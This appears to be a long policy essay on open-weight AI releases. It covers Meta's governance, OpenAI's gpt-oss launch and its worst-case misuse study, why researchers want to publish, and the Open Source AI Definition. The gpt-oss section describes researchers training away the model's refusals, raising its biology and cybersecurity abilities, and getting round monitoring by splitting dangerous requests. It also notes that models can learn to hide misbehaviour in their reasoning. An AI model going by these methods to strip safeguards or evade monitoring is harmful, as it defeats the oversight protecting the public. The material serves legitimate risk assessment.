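This should make it harder for Meta to publish a dangerous model on impulse. Its managers would have to persuade the directors that the model met the criteria, or ask them to approve weaker ones, and a director who disagreed could resign and say why. But because the directors' new power concerns safety, it gives them no obvious way to make Meta keep its promise to publish models, or to stop it from closing a safe one to make more money.

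Even those limits depend heavily on Zuckerberg, who describes Meta as "founder-controlled". He owns 13% of the company but controls 61% of its votes, according to a headline Fortune ran alongside *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). That majority lets him replace directors who oppose him. Doing so would be public and embarrassing, particularly after an essay about the dangers of concentrated power, but lawful.

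Zuckerberg's control makes a coordination agreement easier to enter, because he can commit the whole company, but he can also withdraw that commitment on his own. Another party would do better to insist that Meta write the agreed capability threshold into the board's criteria, publish the criteria, and announce any change several months before it takes effect. The notice period would matter most, because it would give other developers time to respond before Meta released weights that nobody could recall.

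## OpenAI's gpt-oss release

After years of selling access to closed language models, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Meta moved in the opposite direction eight months later, when it closed its flagship model.

### From founding promises to closed models

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders said they would encourage researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents, though they did not promise to publish every model. They had practical motives as well as conviction. In a 2016 email, co-founder Ilya Sutskever treated openness partly as a way to recruit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less.

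In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions over the following months while watching for misuse, and published the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was not yet selling access to language models, so it had little to gain commercially from the delay apart from publicity.

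That changed with GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an API, starting in June 2020. OpenAI gave both a commercial and a safety reason: the income would pay for research, and it could cut off customers who misused the model. It still published some other models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, but no language models for more than five years.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model. On 31 January a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing weights. He replied, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here" (Willison, 2025). Altman added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that a new open source strategy was not OpenAI's highest priority. In the same session he said that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman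 Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. He may well have been sincere about being on the wrong side of history, but he said so just as a good free model was making closed ones harder to sell.

Altman announced an open-weight model in March. Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* recounts that OpenAI postponed it indefinitely in July over safety concerns. OpenAI released it a few weeks later.

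### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI released both models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The scores below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and are the models' best without outside tools such as web search.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Weights used for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
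| Memory needed | 80GB (one data-centre chip) | 16GB (a well-equipped laptop) |
| Closed model it roughly matches, according to OpenAI | o4-mini | o3-mini |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 14.9% | 10.9% |

OpenAI's comparisons with its closed models were slightly generous to gpt-oss. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) claims that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, matches or exceeds o4-mini at competitive programming, but The Decoder reports a rating of 2,622 for gpt-oss-120b and 2,719 for o4-mini. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, gpt-oss-120b solved 62% of the problems, while o4-mini and the stronger o3 solved 68–69%. GPT-5, a closed model released two days after gpt-oss, scored about nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index.

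OpenAI kept its training data and much of its training method secret. It kept "its most valuable IP under wraps", according to a headline in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). The published models handle only text and make up facts more often than OpenAI's larger models do. In its launch post, OpenAI directs customers who want image input or built-in tools to its paid API.

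### Principle and business in the launch

OpenAI said that open models would help smaller organisations and poorer countries that cannot afford closed ones, and that American open models would extend "democratic AI rails". It also wanted to help safety researchers study the models' written reasoning for signs of deception. For this reason it had not trained the models to make that reasoning look acceptable, since such training can teach a model to hide misbehaviour.

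Observers gave more commercial reasons. After talking to people in the industry, Fortune (2025) reported in April that business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt. OpenAI also found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as its lead shrank. *OpenAI's Strategic Shift*, a UNU article, describes the release as a way to gain influence while keeping the most lucrative models separate from the free ones.

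The launch post supports part of the commercial explanation. OpenAI wrote that open models "complement our hosted models", and it made gpt-oss compatible with the software interface that its paying customers use. A hospital could run gpt-oss on its own machines for patient records and send harder questions that contain no private data to GPT-5. Without an OpenAI model it could run itself, the hospital might build its whole system around DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models.

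OpenAI arranged for Amazon, Microsoft and many smaller companies to offer gpt-oss from the first day. Unlike Meta and Moonshot, which later used licence clauses to try to earn money from hosting, it did not seek income from these services. Mistral sells support for its models, but OpenAI says it provides none to people who run gpt-oss on their own or a third party's machines. Any commercial benefit must therefore come indirectly, through customers who also buy its closed models, or through reputation and political goodwill.

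The release is most consistent with mixed motives, with OpenAI acting on its belief in openness once doing so put little of its income at risk. If the company had always believed in publishing language models, it could have released one of this modest strength long before R1. The licence is also less strict than OpenAI might have chosen if it had wanted only to protect its income.

### The test of worst-case misuse

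Developers have often tested whether an open model refuses dangerous requests, but these tests are of little use for predicting what happens after release, because people with the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how far a capable attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b's dangerous abilities, and whether the result would be more capable than models people could already use.

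OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Playing this role, they used OpenAI's own training methods to stop the model from refusing and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They cut refusals to nearly zero while keeping the model's general abilities. Since the model's safeguards would not stop such an attacker, the case for publishing it had to rest on the limits of its capabilities.

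OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets a capability threshold called "High". A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared their modified model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High. In biology, they also compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

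| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the most capable, often by little |
| Biology, four tests with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | Never better | Not compared |

The modified model was good at answering written questions about biology but fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as stopping too early or managing its time badly, and none of the models, including o3, could complete a simulated network attack without hints. AISI's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 on other simulated networks showed that this last result is now out of date for open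 models in general.

OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge of biology before release. It filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, so reducing the data seems to have had little effect.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. They wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", though OpenAI also considered other evidence, such as likely threats and available safeguards. Three independent expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI says it adopted many of their recommendations.

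OpenAI had defined the High threshold before it ran the test, which makes the result more credible. It had also already applied the threshold to one of its own products. On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before publishing gpt-oss, it released ChatGPT Agent as a closed service and treated it as High in biology. But Wallace and colleagues set no limit on how much better than existing open models a new one may be, so OpenAI had considerable discretion in judging that the marginal risk was small.

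### How much the test can support

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training. This makes the marginal risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was, because an attacker could have improved those models too. Other weaknesses make the risk look smaller. The researchers had fairly little specialised training data, gave the model only simple tools, and did not try restoring the material that OpenAI had filtered out. A well-funded attacker with more time might have done better. The researchers acknowledge all of this, and add that most of their tests measure harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

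The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from the public service by tricking it or splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts. If attackers can do this easily, an open model no better than o3 adds little to what they can do. If OpenAI's monitoring usually catches them, the same model lets them do things they couldn't reliably do before. The comparison with other open models avoids this difficulty, since nobody monitors those either.

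Judging each release by marginal risk also allows danger to build up gradually. If each new open model scores three points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each developer considers three points too little to matter, the best open model will have gained 30 points after ten releases without any developer having decided to accept an increase that large. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach High if progress continues, and that safe releases will then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks.

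Publishing such a test could also teach attackers how to modify the model. The researchers replied that they had described their procedure only in general terms, and they did not release the modified weights.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has released other open-weight models for narrower purposes. On 29 October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of modified gpt-oss models that classify messages according to a safety policy the user writes (OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025)). According to a catalogue entry, LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026), in 2026 it published Privacy Filter, which finds personal information in text so that users can remove it. Both use the Apache 2.0 licence and are useful to other developers, but they compete very little with ChatGPT.

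OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose open-weight model stronger than gpt-oss-120b. In April 2026 OpenAI still described it on Hugging Face as its most advanced open model. The nine releases OpenAI lists between 9 July and 4 November 2026 include several generations of closed language models but no open-weight ones. In August OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of a chip it had designed (OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*).

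OpenAI has continued to speak favorably of open models in public. In July 2026 Altman wrote that he wanted the United States to win "both in open source and proprietary models", according to NDTV Profit's *'US Must Win The AI Race'* (2026), and OpenAI belatedly signed that month's industry letter defending open weights. If OpenAI had kept replacing gpt-oss with newer open models as its closed models improved, that would have been stronger evidence of a principled commitment. Meta began to do roughly this with Muse Spark Open.

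### What OpenAI would want in exchange for stopping

OpenAI loses little by publishing a model well below its own frontier, because customers who need the best model still have to pay for it. If it also gained a great deal from publishing, it would demand a lot in exchange for agreeing to stop. But OpenAI has gone a long time without replacing gpt-oss, which suggests that its gains from publishing such models are modest too.

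Rivals' open models change both sides of this calculation. The table shows a simplified case in which OpenAI considers publishing a model one generation behind its best. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

| Rivals' open models | Gains from publishing, minus the cost of preparing the release | Income if the model stays closed | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None as good | 20 | 60 | −40 |
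| One about as good | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Several much better | −5 | 0 | −5 |

At first OpenAI keeps the model closed without anyone paying it to do so. Once a rival gives away a similar model, most of the paying customers leave anyway, so OpenAI publishes its own to help keep some of them using its tools. At that point it would agree to keep the model closed for a little over $20 million. When rivals' free models become much better, too few people want OpenAI's old model for publishing it to cover the cost of testing and preparing it. To win users back, OpenAI would have to publish a stronger model, which might bring in $80 million but cost it $200 million in lost sales, so it publishes nothing.

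This sequence roughly fits the closed years before R1, the gpt-oss release, and the lack of a successor. The balance could shift again. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir were publicly recommending open models as a way to control costs. If enough customers follow that advice, OpenAI may lose so much of the 200 that publishing a stronger model becomes worthwhile.

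Rivals' releases also reduce the marginal risk of a new open model, since attackers already have something similar. The commercial and safety arguments for publishing gpt-oss therefore became stronger at the same time, which is why outsiders can infer so little about OpenAI's motives from the release. For the same reason, a reciprocal agreement to stop publishing could work better than payment. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba stopped publishing, then once the copies already in circulation became obsolete, OpenAI would regain paying customers and have a stronger safety reason to keep its own models closed.

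Other developers would gain little if OpenAI promised in return to stop releasing open-weight models. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored about 11 points higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index, so withholding another model at gpt-oss-120b's level would hardly delay anyone. Other developers should ask OpenAI for a larger concession, such as applying an agreed capability threshold to its closed models as well.

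## Researchers who want to publish

A laboratory's managers may see openness purely as a business tactic while many of their researchers believe in it. If those researchers are hard to replace and could easily find work elsewhere, the managers have to take that belief seriously, and the company may act for years as if its managers shared it. Openness also makes recruitment easier, which is one reason a developer would need more in return before agreeing to give it up.

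### Why scientists expect to publish

Many AI researchers trained at universities, where publishing is both an obligation and the way to get a job. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the classic account of that obligation, the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists hold each other to. The two he called communism and organised scepticism matter most for publishing.

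Merton used "communism" to mean that findings belong to the scientific community. A discoverer can claim recognition for a result but has no special right to control its use. Scientists disapprove of secrecy even when it has no selfish purpose. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. The writer Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but thought such a man "selfish and anti-social".

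Organised scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement and test claims against evidence and logic. Other researchers can do this properly only if they can see the work. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science more to scrutiny by fellow experts than to scientists' good character.

Publishing builds a career because recognition is all that scientists own of their discoveries, and they can't get it for work that nobody has seen. Any employer can judge a young researcher's ability from their papers, but only colleagues know who made a secret improvement to a company's model.

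Merton argued that scientists have an interest in sharing once their profession rewards it and punishes secrecy, and that those who have absorbed the norm also feel bad about breaking it. He didn't assume that scientists were unusually selfless. Conviction and ambition usually lead to the same behaviour, so an employer can't easily tell from a long list of publications which one drives a researcher. Merton inferred the norms he described from what scientists praised and condemned, and later sociologists pointed out that scientists often keep secrets too.

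### The price of permission to publish

If scientists value publishing, they should accept lower pay from an employer that allows it. Comparing different scientists' salaries can hide this, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose one biologist has offers of $150,000 from a company that lets her publish and $170,000 from one that doesn't, while a less sought-after biologist has offers of $100,000 and $115,000 from the same two companies. Choosing to publish would lower her pay by $20,000 and his by $15,000. But if she takes the job that allows publishing and he takes the one that forbids it, the biologist who can publish earns $35,000 more than the one who can't.

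The economist Scott Stern got around this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. He compared each person's offers with one another, which removes differences in how able employers thought the candidates were. Offers that gave more room for science came with lower wages, even when he left out university jobs, but this result depended critically on comparing offers to the same person.

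Stern's method can't fully isolate the value of publishing, since a company that lets its scientists publish may also offer better colleagues or more interesting projects. A wage discount also doesn't show why scientists accept lower pay. They may care about shared knowledge, or they may expect their papers to help them get a better job later.

*The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about how much extra pay they would want from an industry job that restricted publishing. The answers varied widely, and some scientists would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Other things being equal, those who valued publishing mainly as a way to advance in the job market wanted less compensation than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge. This makes sense, because money can replace a career benefit more easily than a contribution to science.

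More able and better-trained scientists also wanted more compensation. A secretive laboratory may therefore have to pay much more to satisfy the researchers it most wants than to satisfy average ones. But answering a survey is easier than turning down a real salary, and AI researchers may differ from biologists. The evidence about AI researchers is less systematic and consists mostly of what laboratory leaders have written and where their staff have gone.

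### What OpenAI's founders wanted from openness

To hire its first researchers, OpenAI had to compete with DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Elon Musk, an OpenAI founder, recalled that he and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, both tried to recruit Ilya Sutskever in 2015, and that Sutskever "went back and forth". At the time, according to Fortune (2023), Musk imagined OpenAI as an open-source non-profit that would counterbalance Google.

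On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever emailed Musk about an article on a "hard takeoff", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities grow extremely fast. In the email, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, he warned that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. But he considered sharing everything the right strategy "for recruitment purposes" in the short and possibly medium term, and Musk replied "Yup".

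When Musk later sued the company, OpenAI (2024) quoted the email to show that he had accepted its plans, but the quotation in its main text stops just before the words about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. That fairly describes the reason Sutskever gave for sharing research, but his reason for eventually stopping was safety, and he still wanted everyone to benefit from the finished technology.

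Someone who joined OpenAI in 2016 because it shared its work was relying on a policy that its leading scientist already expected to end.

### Why DeepSeek publishes

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave a similar reason in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, but drew the opposite conclusion about the future. He said that keeping a model closed protects a company from competitors only temporarily, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage is its team. Publishing papers and releasing models "do not cost us anything", he said, and researchers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others build on their work. He called open source more a cultural behaviour than a commercial one and promised that DeepSeek would not become closed.

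But if the team is the company's main advantage, a culture that attracts good people is also commercially valuable. So in 2024, Liang's belief and his business interest both favoured publishing. Even so, when the interviewer asked how DeepSeek stayed attractive to top researchers, he talked about how hard its problems were. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek also tries to leave its staff half their working time for their own projects. Some of them might stay for that freedom and the computing power even if DeepSeek published less.

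Others may care a lot about seeing strangers use their work. Kevin Xu, a technology writer quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, says most Chinese engineers are thrilled when a foreign company uses their open-source projects, and will fix bugs for it day and night without pay. This is the recognition Merton described, but it comes from use instead of citations. Not every Chinese employer thinks this recognition is worth paying for. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, called open source "a kind of IQ tax".

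Publishing costs DeepSeek more now than it did in 2024, when the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for everything. DeepSeek raised $7 billion from investors in June 2026, and companies that run its models on their own machines pay it nothing. Liang nevertheless told investors that DeepSeek's most advanced models would probably stay open, according to a meeting transcript reported in The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Fortune (2026) notes that Bloomberg had not verified the online posts about the meeting. If the transcript is accurate, his statement is modest evidence that he supports openness on principle, since investors would usually rather hear that a company will charge for its best product.

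Openness can also help recruitment, including at rival laboratories. Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, cites a former GitHub employee's argument that open code and models are a talent pipeline and one reason China produces about half of the world's AI researchers. But a student who learns by modifying Alibaba's Qwen can later work for Moonshot, so any single company has only a weak reason to keep publishing for the sake of recruitment.

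### DeepMind's stricter rules

Citing seven current and former scientists, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Those papers introduced the design behind most large language models, and Google's competitors built their products on it.

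Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind reportedly held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. A six-month wait only delays the sharing that Merton described. Suppressing unfavourable results does more harm to organised scepticism, because outsiders then have to judge the models from a favourable selection of results.

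Many researchers have since left DeepMind. Of the people who left in the 12 months to August 2026, about 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for people who care about research.

Open weights were probably not a major reason for leaving, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which together hired 39% of those who left, both keep their best models closed. Some people may have wanted more freedom to publish papers, but DeepMind also had other problems. A separate Fortune (2026) report describes stalled models, missed deadlines and burnt-out staff, and Hassabis resigned in August. Researchers often leave a laboratory that is falling behind, whatever its publication rules.

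### Papers and weights

A laboratory can decide separately whether to publish a paper and whether to release the weights. OpenAI published a long research paper on GPT-3 but did not release its weights, and it later released the weights of gpt-oss without much of a paper.

Publishing a paper helps a researcher's career more than releasing weights does. A paper names its authors and explains what was new, so they can take the credit to their next employer. A file of weights is the work of a large team and doesn't show who had which idea. But releasing weights does more for organised scepticism, because outsiders can run the model and check a paper's claims about it. It also brings the recognition through use that Xu describes.

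Publishing a paper may hurt a company's competitive position more than releasing weights. A rival can use a better training method from a paper in its own next model, but would struggle to work out that method from the weights. DeepMind's embargo fits this concern. Weights usually pose the greater risk of misuse, because a person who downloads them can use the model immediately, while a reader of the paper would still need data, chips and a skilled team.

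### How much staff can constrain management

Researchers have the most power over an employer before they join. Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun in 2013 to found its AI research lab, and LeCun has said he made open research a condition of taking the job. He could then recruit other academics on the same terms. A company that breaks such a promise risks losing the lab's founder and the people who joined because of him.

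LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, a few months before it closed the weights of its flagship model. His departure is weak evidence of how strongly researchers feel about openness, because he also disagreed with Meta about research. He thought language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left to start a company working on systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

Staff can also threaten to leave together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board brought him back, and it did so within days. There is no public sign that staff used this power to defend open weights, even when OpenAI decided to keep GPT-3 closed. Several senior researchers left soon after that decision to found Anthropic, but they kept their own models closed too.

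This power also weakens as the staff changes. Many of the people in Meta's new AI group arrived in the summer of 2025, just as Zuckerberg was becoming more cautious about open weights. Meta had not promised them openness when it hired them, and researchers who cared most about it had reason to apply elsewhere.

### Whether pay has replaced publication

Meta and OpenAI both kept hiring leading researchers as they became less open, often for very large sums. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how widely it made such offers. This might suggest that money has replaced publication as the way to attract researchers.

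For some of them it probably has. The life-science survey suggests that money is most persuasive to people who publish to advance their careers, and they may now need papers less. Having worked on a famous model is a strong qualification in itself, and people quickly learn who did what because the few laboratories constantly hire from each other.

But pay would have risen even if every laboratory had stayed open, because companies with huge budgets were competing for a small number of people. High pay at a secretive laboratory therefore doesn't show that the money is compensation for secrecy. Testing that would require repeating Stern's comparison with AI researchers who hold several offers at once, some from laboratories that let them publish. Researchers may also choose a closed laboratory for reasons other than pay, such as because it has the most computing power or because they trust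 its leaders to handle dangerous models carefully.

### What an agreement on weights would cost in recruitment

A coordination agreement could stop laboratories from publishing the weights of certain models but still let them publish papers. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers whom it can't easily replace. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the survey.

| Researchers | Number | Extra pay each wants if the laboratory publishes neither papers nor weights | Extra pay each wants if it withholds only weights |
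|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to publishing | 30 | $0 | $0 |
| Publish to advance their careers | 50 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Publish to advance knowledge | 20 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Total for the laboratory | 100 | $15 million | $4.5 million |

Withholding only the weights costs this laboratory less than a third as much. Both totals are small compared with a single $100 million bonus, so a large company could afford them. A university group or a small start-up could not, and the freedom to publish papers would matter much more to them.

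The cost could be higher if the laboratory has to give everyone the same raise, or if some researchers would leave whatever they were paid. It could be lower if every leading laboratory agrees to withhold the same models than if one does so alone. Under such an agreement, a researcher who resigns in protest has few places to go that are more open. An agreement that also restricted papers would lose part of this advantage, since some researchers would move to universities, where they could still publish.

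Leaving papers unrestricted weakens the agreement a little, because other developers can learn from them how to build similar models. If that is a serious worry, the parties could delay the few papers that explain how to reproduce a restricted model, much as DeepMind already delays strategic ones. They could also let outside scientists test the model under supervision, which would preserve some of the scrutiny that Merton valued.

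DeepSeek would probably find such an agreement harder to accept than Meta or OpenAI would. Liang promised in his 2024 interview that DeepSeek would not become closed, and some of its engineers may care more about strangers using their models than about citations of their papers. An agreement that covered only models above a capability threshold would let those engineers keep publishing every model below it.

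## Free software, open source and the 2024 Open Source AI Definition

Many programmers who publish AI models learned to share their work from the free software movement, which the American programmer Richard Stallman started in 1983. Stallman and the Free Software Foundation, which he set up in 1985, hold that people have a moral right to control the software they use. In 1998 some of the movement's members began promoting much the same licences under the name "open source", arguing mainly that open development produces better programs. The Open Source Initiative dates from that year.

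### The four freedoms and the 1998 split

Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit, and usually convert it into a file that a computer can run. Someone who has only the converted file can use the program but can hardly change it. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, from Stallman's effort to build a free operating system, calls a program free if its users have four freedoms:

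- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it, which requires the source code.
- Freedom 2: to pass on exact copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on modified versions.

"Free" refers to liberty and has nothing to do with price, so a company can sell free software.

In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, the programmer Richard Stallman recounts that some supporters of the term "open source" saw it as a way to market free software to executives who might not want to hear about right and wrong, while others rejected the ethical claims altogether. The free software and open source camps still accept nearly the same licences and often work on the same projects, so their disagreement rarely affects what they publish.

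Free software and open source supporters respond differently when a closed program works better. In Stallman's account, an open source enthusiast with no interest in freedom would be surprised that the company had managed it and ask, "How can I get a copy?" A free software activist would reject the program, do the job some other way and support a free replacement.

Stallman is describing people he disagrees with, and he admits that a minority of open source supporters care about freedom. The Open Source Initiative itself took the four freedoms in its AI definition from the free software movement. But his test is useful for AI, because the best closed models are months ahead of the best open ones. A programmer who favours open models only because they work well should switch when a closed model works better, while one who agrees with Stallman should put up with the weaker model.

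### Why neither tradition allows bans on harmful uses

Freedom 0 covers every person, organisation and purpose. If a licence bans people from using a program to design weapons, the program isn't free software, however good the reason for the ban. The Open Source Initiative's definition for software would also exclude it, because that definition rules out licences that discriminate against a field of activity.

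Some AI developers want such bans anyway. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under the first "OpenRAIL" licence for models. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that people may use, modify and share a model under this kind of licence for free, but must respect a list of forbidden uses and pass the list on with any modified version. By January 2024, about 41,700 repositories on Hugging Face had a "responsible AI licence" (RAIL). Supporters argue that without such licences, a developer worried about misuse would have to choose between releasing a model without conditions and not releasing it at all.

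In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called these licences nonfree and unethical. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, it argued that denying people a program also prevents them from using it for the common good. Instead, it wants governments to support free tools and developers to use strong copyleft licences, which require modified versions to stay free. This doesn't really address the fear of a dangerous model, since providing free tools for good purposes doesn't stop other people from misusing the model.

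A use restriction may not stop people who intend to misuse a model, since they can ignore the licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that developers need better ways to find out whether users obey these clauses. For now the restrictions mostly affect law-abiding users, such as a hospital whose lawyers worry that a vague clause might cover its diagnostic tool.

### What the AI definition requires

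The Open Source Initiative began working on a definition for AI in 2022. Companies were already calling very different releases "open source", and European lawmakers were writing exemptions for open source AI without an agreed definition of it. The initiative published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. To meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must provide:

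- the weights and other parameters, on terms that protect these freedoms;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that selected and processed the data;
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The same requirements apply to a developer that offers only "open source weights". OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, an approved open source licence, but the weights don't appear to qualify because OpenAI kept the training data and much of the training method secret.

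The definition for software requires developers to provide a program as source code, the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. The equivalent for AI was much less obvious. In early 2024 volunteers studied four systems, including Llama 2 and the research model Pythia, and voted on which components people need. Their votes put training datasets in the "maybe required" category. The Open Source Initiative made only the higher-ranked components mandatory, and acknowledges that it drew this line arbitrarily to see what would happen. It then checked whether a definition without compulsory datasets would still admit Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, and exclude Llama 2.

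The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that what a developer must do about its training data depends on the law.

| Training data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Data that anyone may copy and share | Share it |
| Public data that the developer may not be able to republish | List it and give its location |
| Data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee | List it and explain where to get it |
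| Data that nobody can lawfully share, such as patient records | Describe its origin, contents and processing in detail |

A hospital could use the description in the last row to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The initiative wanted open source AI to be possible in fields like medicine, where privacy law prevents developers from publishing the data. Copyright can also prevent publication. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that European law allows developers to train on some copyrighted works but not to redistribute them, and that the rules differ between countries.

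### The objection that the data should be compulsory

Six days before the initiative published its definition, the Free Software Foundation announced that it was working on its own criteria (*Free Software Supporter*, 2024). In a statement quoted by FOSS Force, the foundation holds that a machine learning application isn't free unless all its training data is free too. In its February 2025 slides for FOSDEM, a conference for free software developers, the foundation added that users should be able to retrain a system from scratch as well as train it further.

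One argument for this position is that outsiders who can't see a model's dataset can't help collect and curate it. A contributor to *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, wrote that most of the work on many models seems to go into these tasks. Other critics wanted anyone to be able to reproduce a model from the original data and scripts. Members of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes free software, discussed a stricter rule in 2025, and the proposal Debian published acknowledges that it would exclude some models that may satisfy the initiative's definition.

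The initiative replies that people usually modify a finished model by training it further, without the original data. It also notes that its definition for software never required anyone to be able to rebuild a program exactly. It argues that requiring all the training data would limit open source AI to the tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

The legal part of this reply is strong, but the claim about how people modify models is weaker. Further training is enough to adapt a model to a new task. It helps less with finding out whether an attacker planted a few hundred documents in the training data, and a description of the dataset would rarely reveal them. The niche is also growing. In its 2025 report, the initiative welcomed new open datasets and the OLMo models, which the research institute Ai2 trains entirely on open data.

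Both organisations would let the hospital build its system. The Free Software Foundation accepts that some developers may have valid moral reasons for a nonfree machine learning application, and patient privacy is a likely example. It would still call the system nonfree, whereas the Open Source Initiative would call it open source if the hospital met the other requirements. They disagree mainly about whether the label should describe what users receive or the most that the law lets a developer give them.

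The foundation may be close to finishing its work. PulseAugur's *Free Software Foundation defines criteria for freedom in machine learning* reports that the working group has concluded and that the foundation is drafting a formal definition. This source is an automated summary, so it is not very reliable.

### The objection that the definition is too strict

Meta had the most to lose from the definition because it advertised Llama as open source. The Decoder noted at the time that Llama did not meet the definition because Meta kept its training data private and restricted use of the models. Meta's spokespeople answered that there was no single definition of open source AI and that older definitions didn't capture the complexity of current models. Some other companies told the Open Source Initiative that the drafting had moved too fast for them to agree on an official position.

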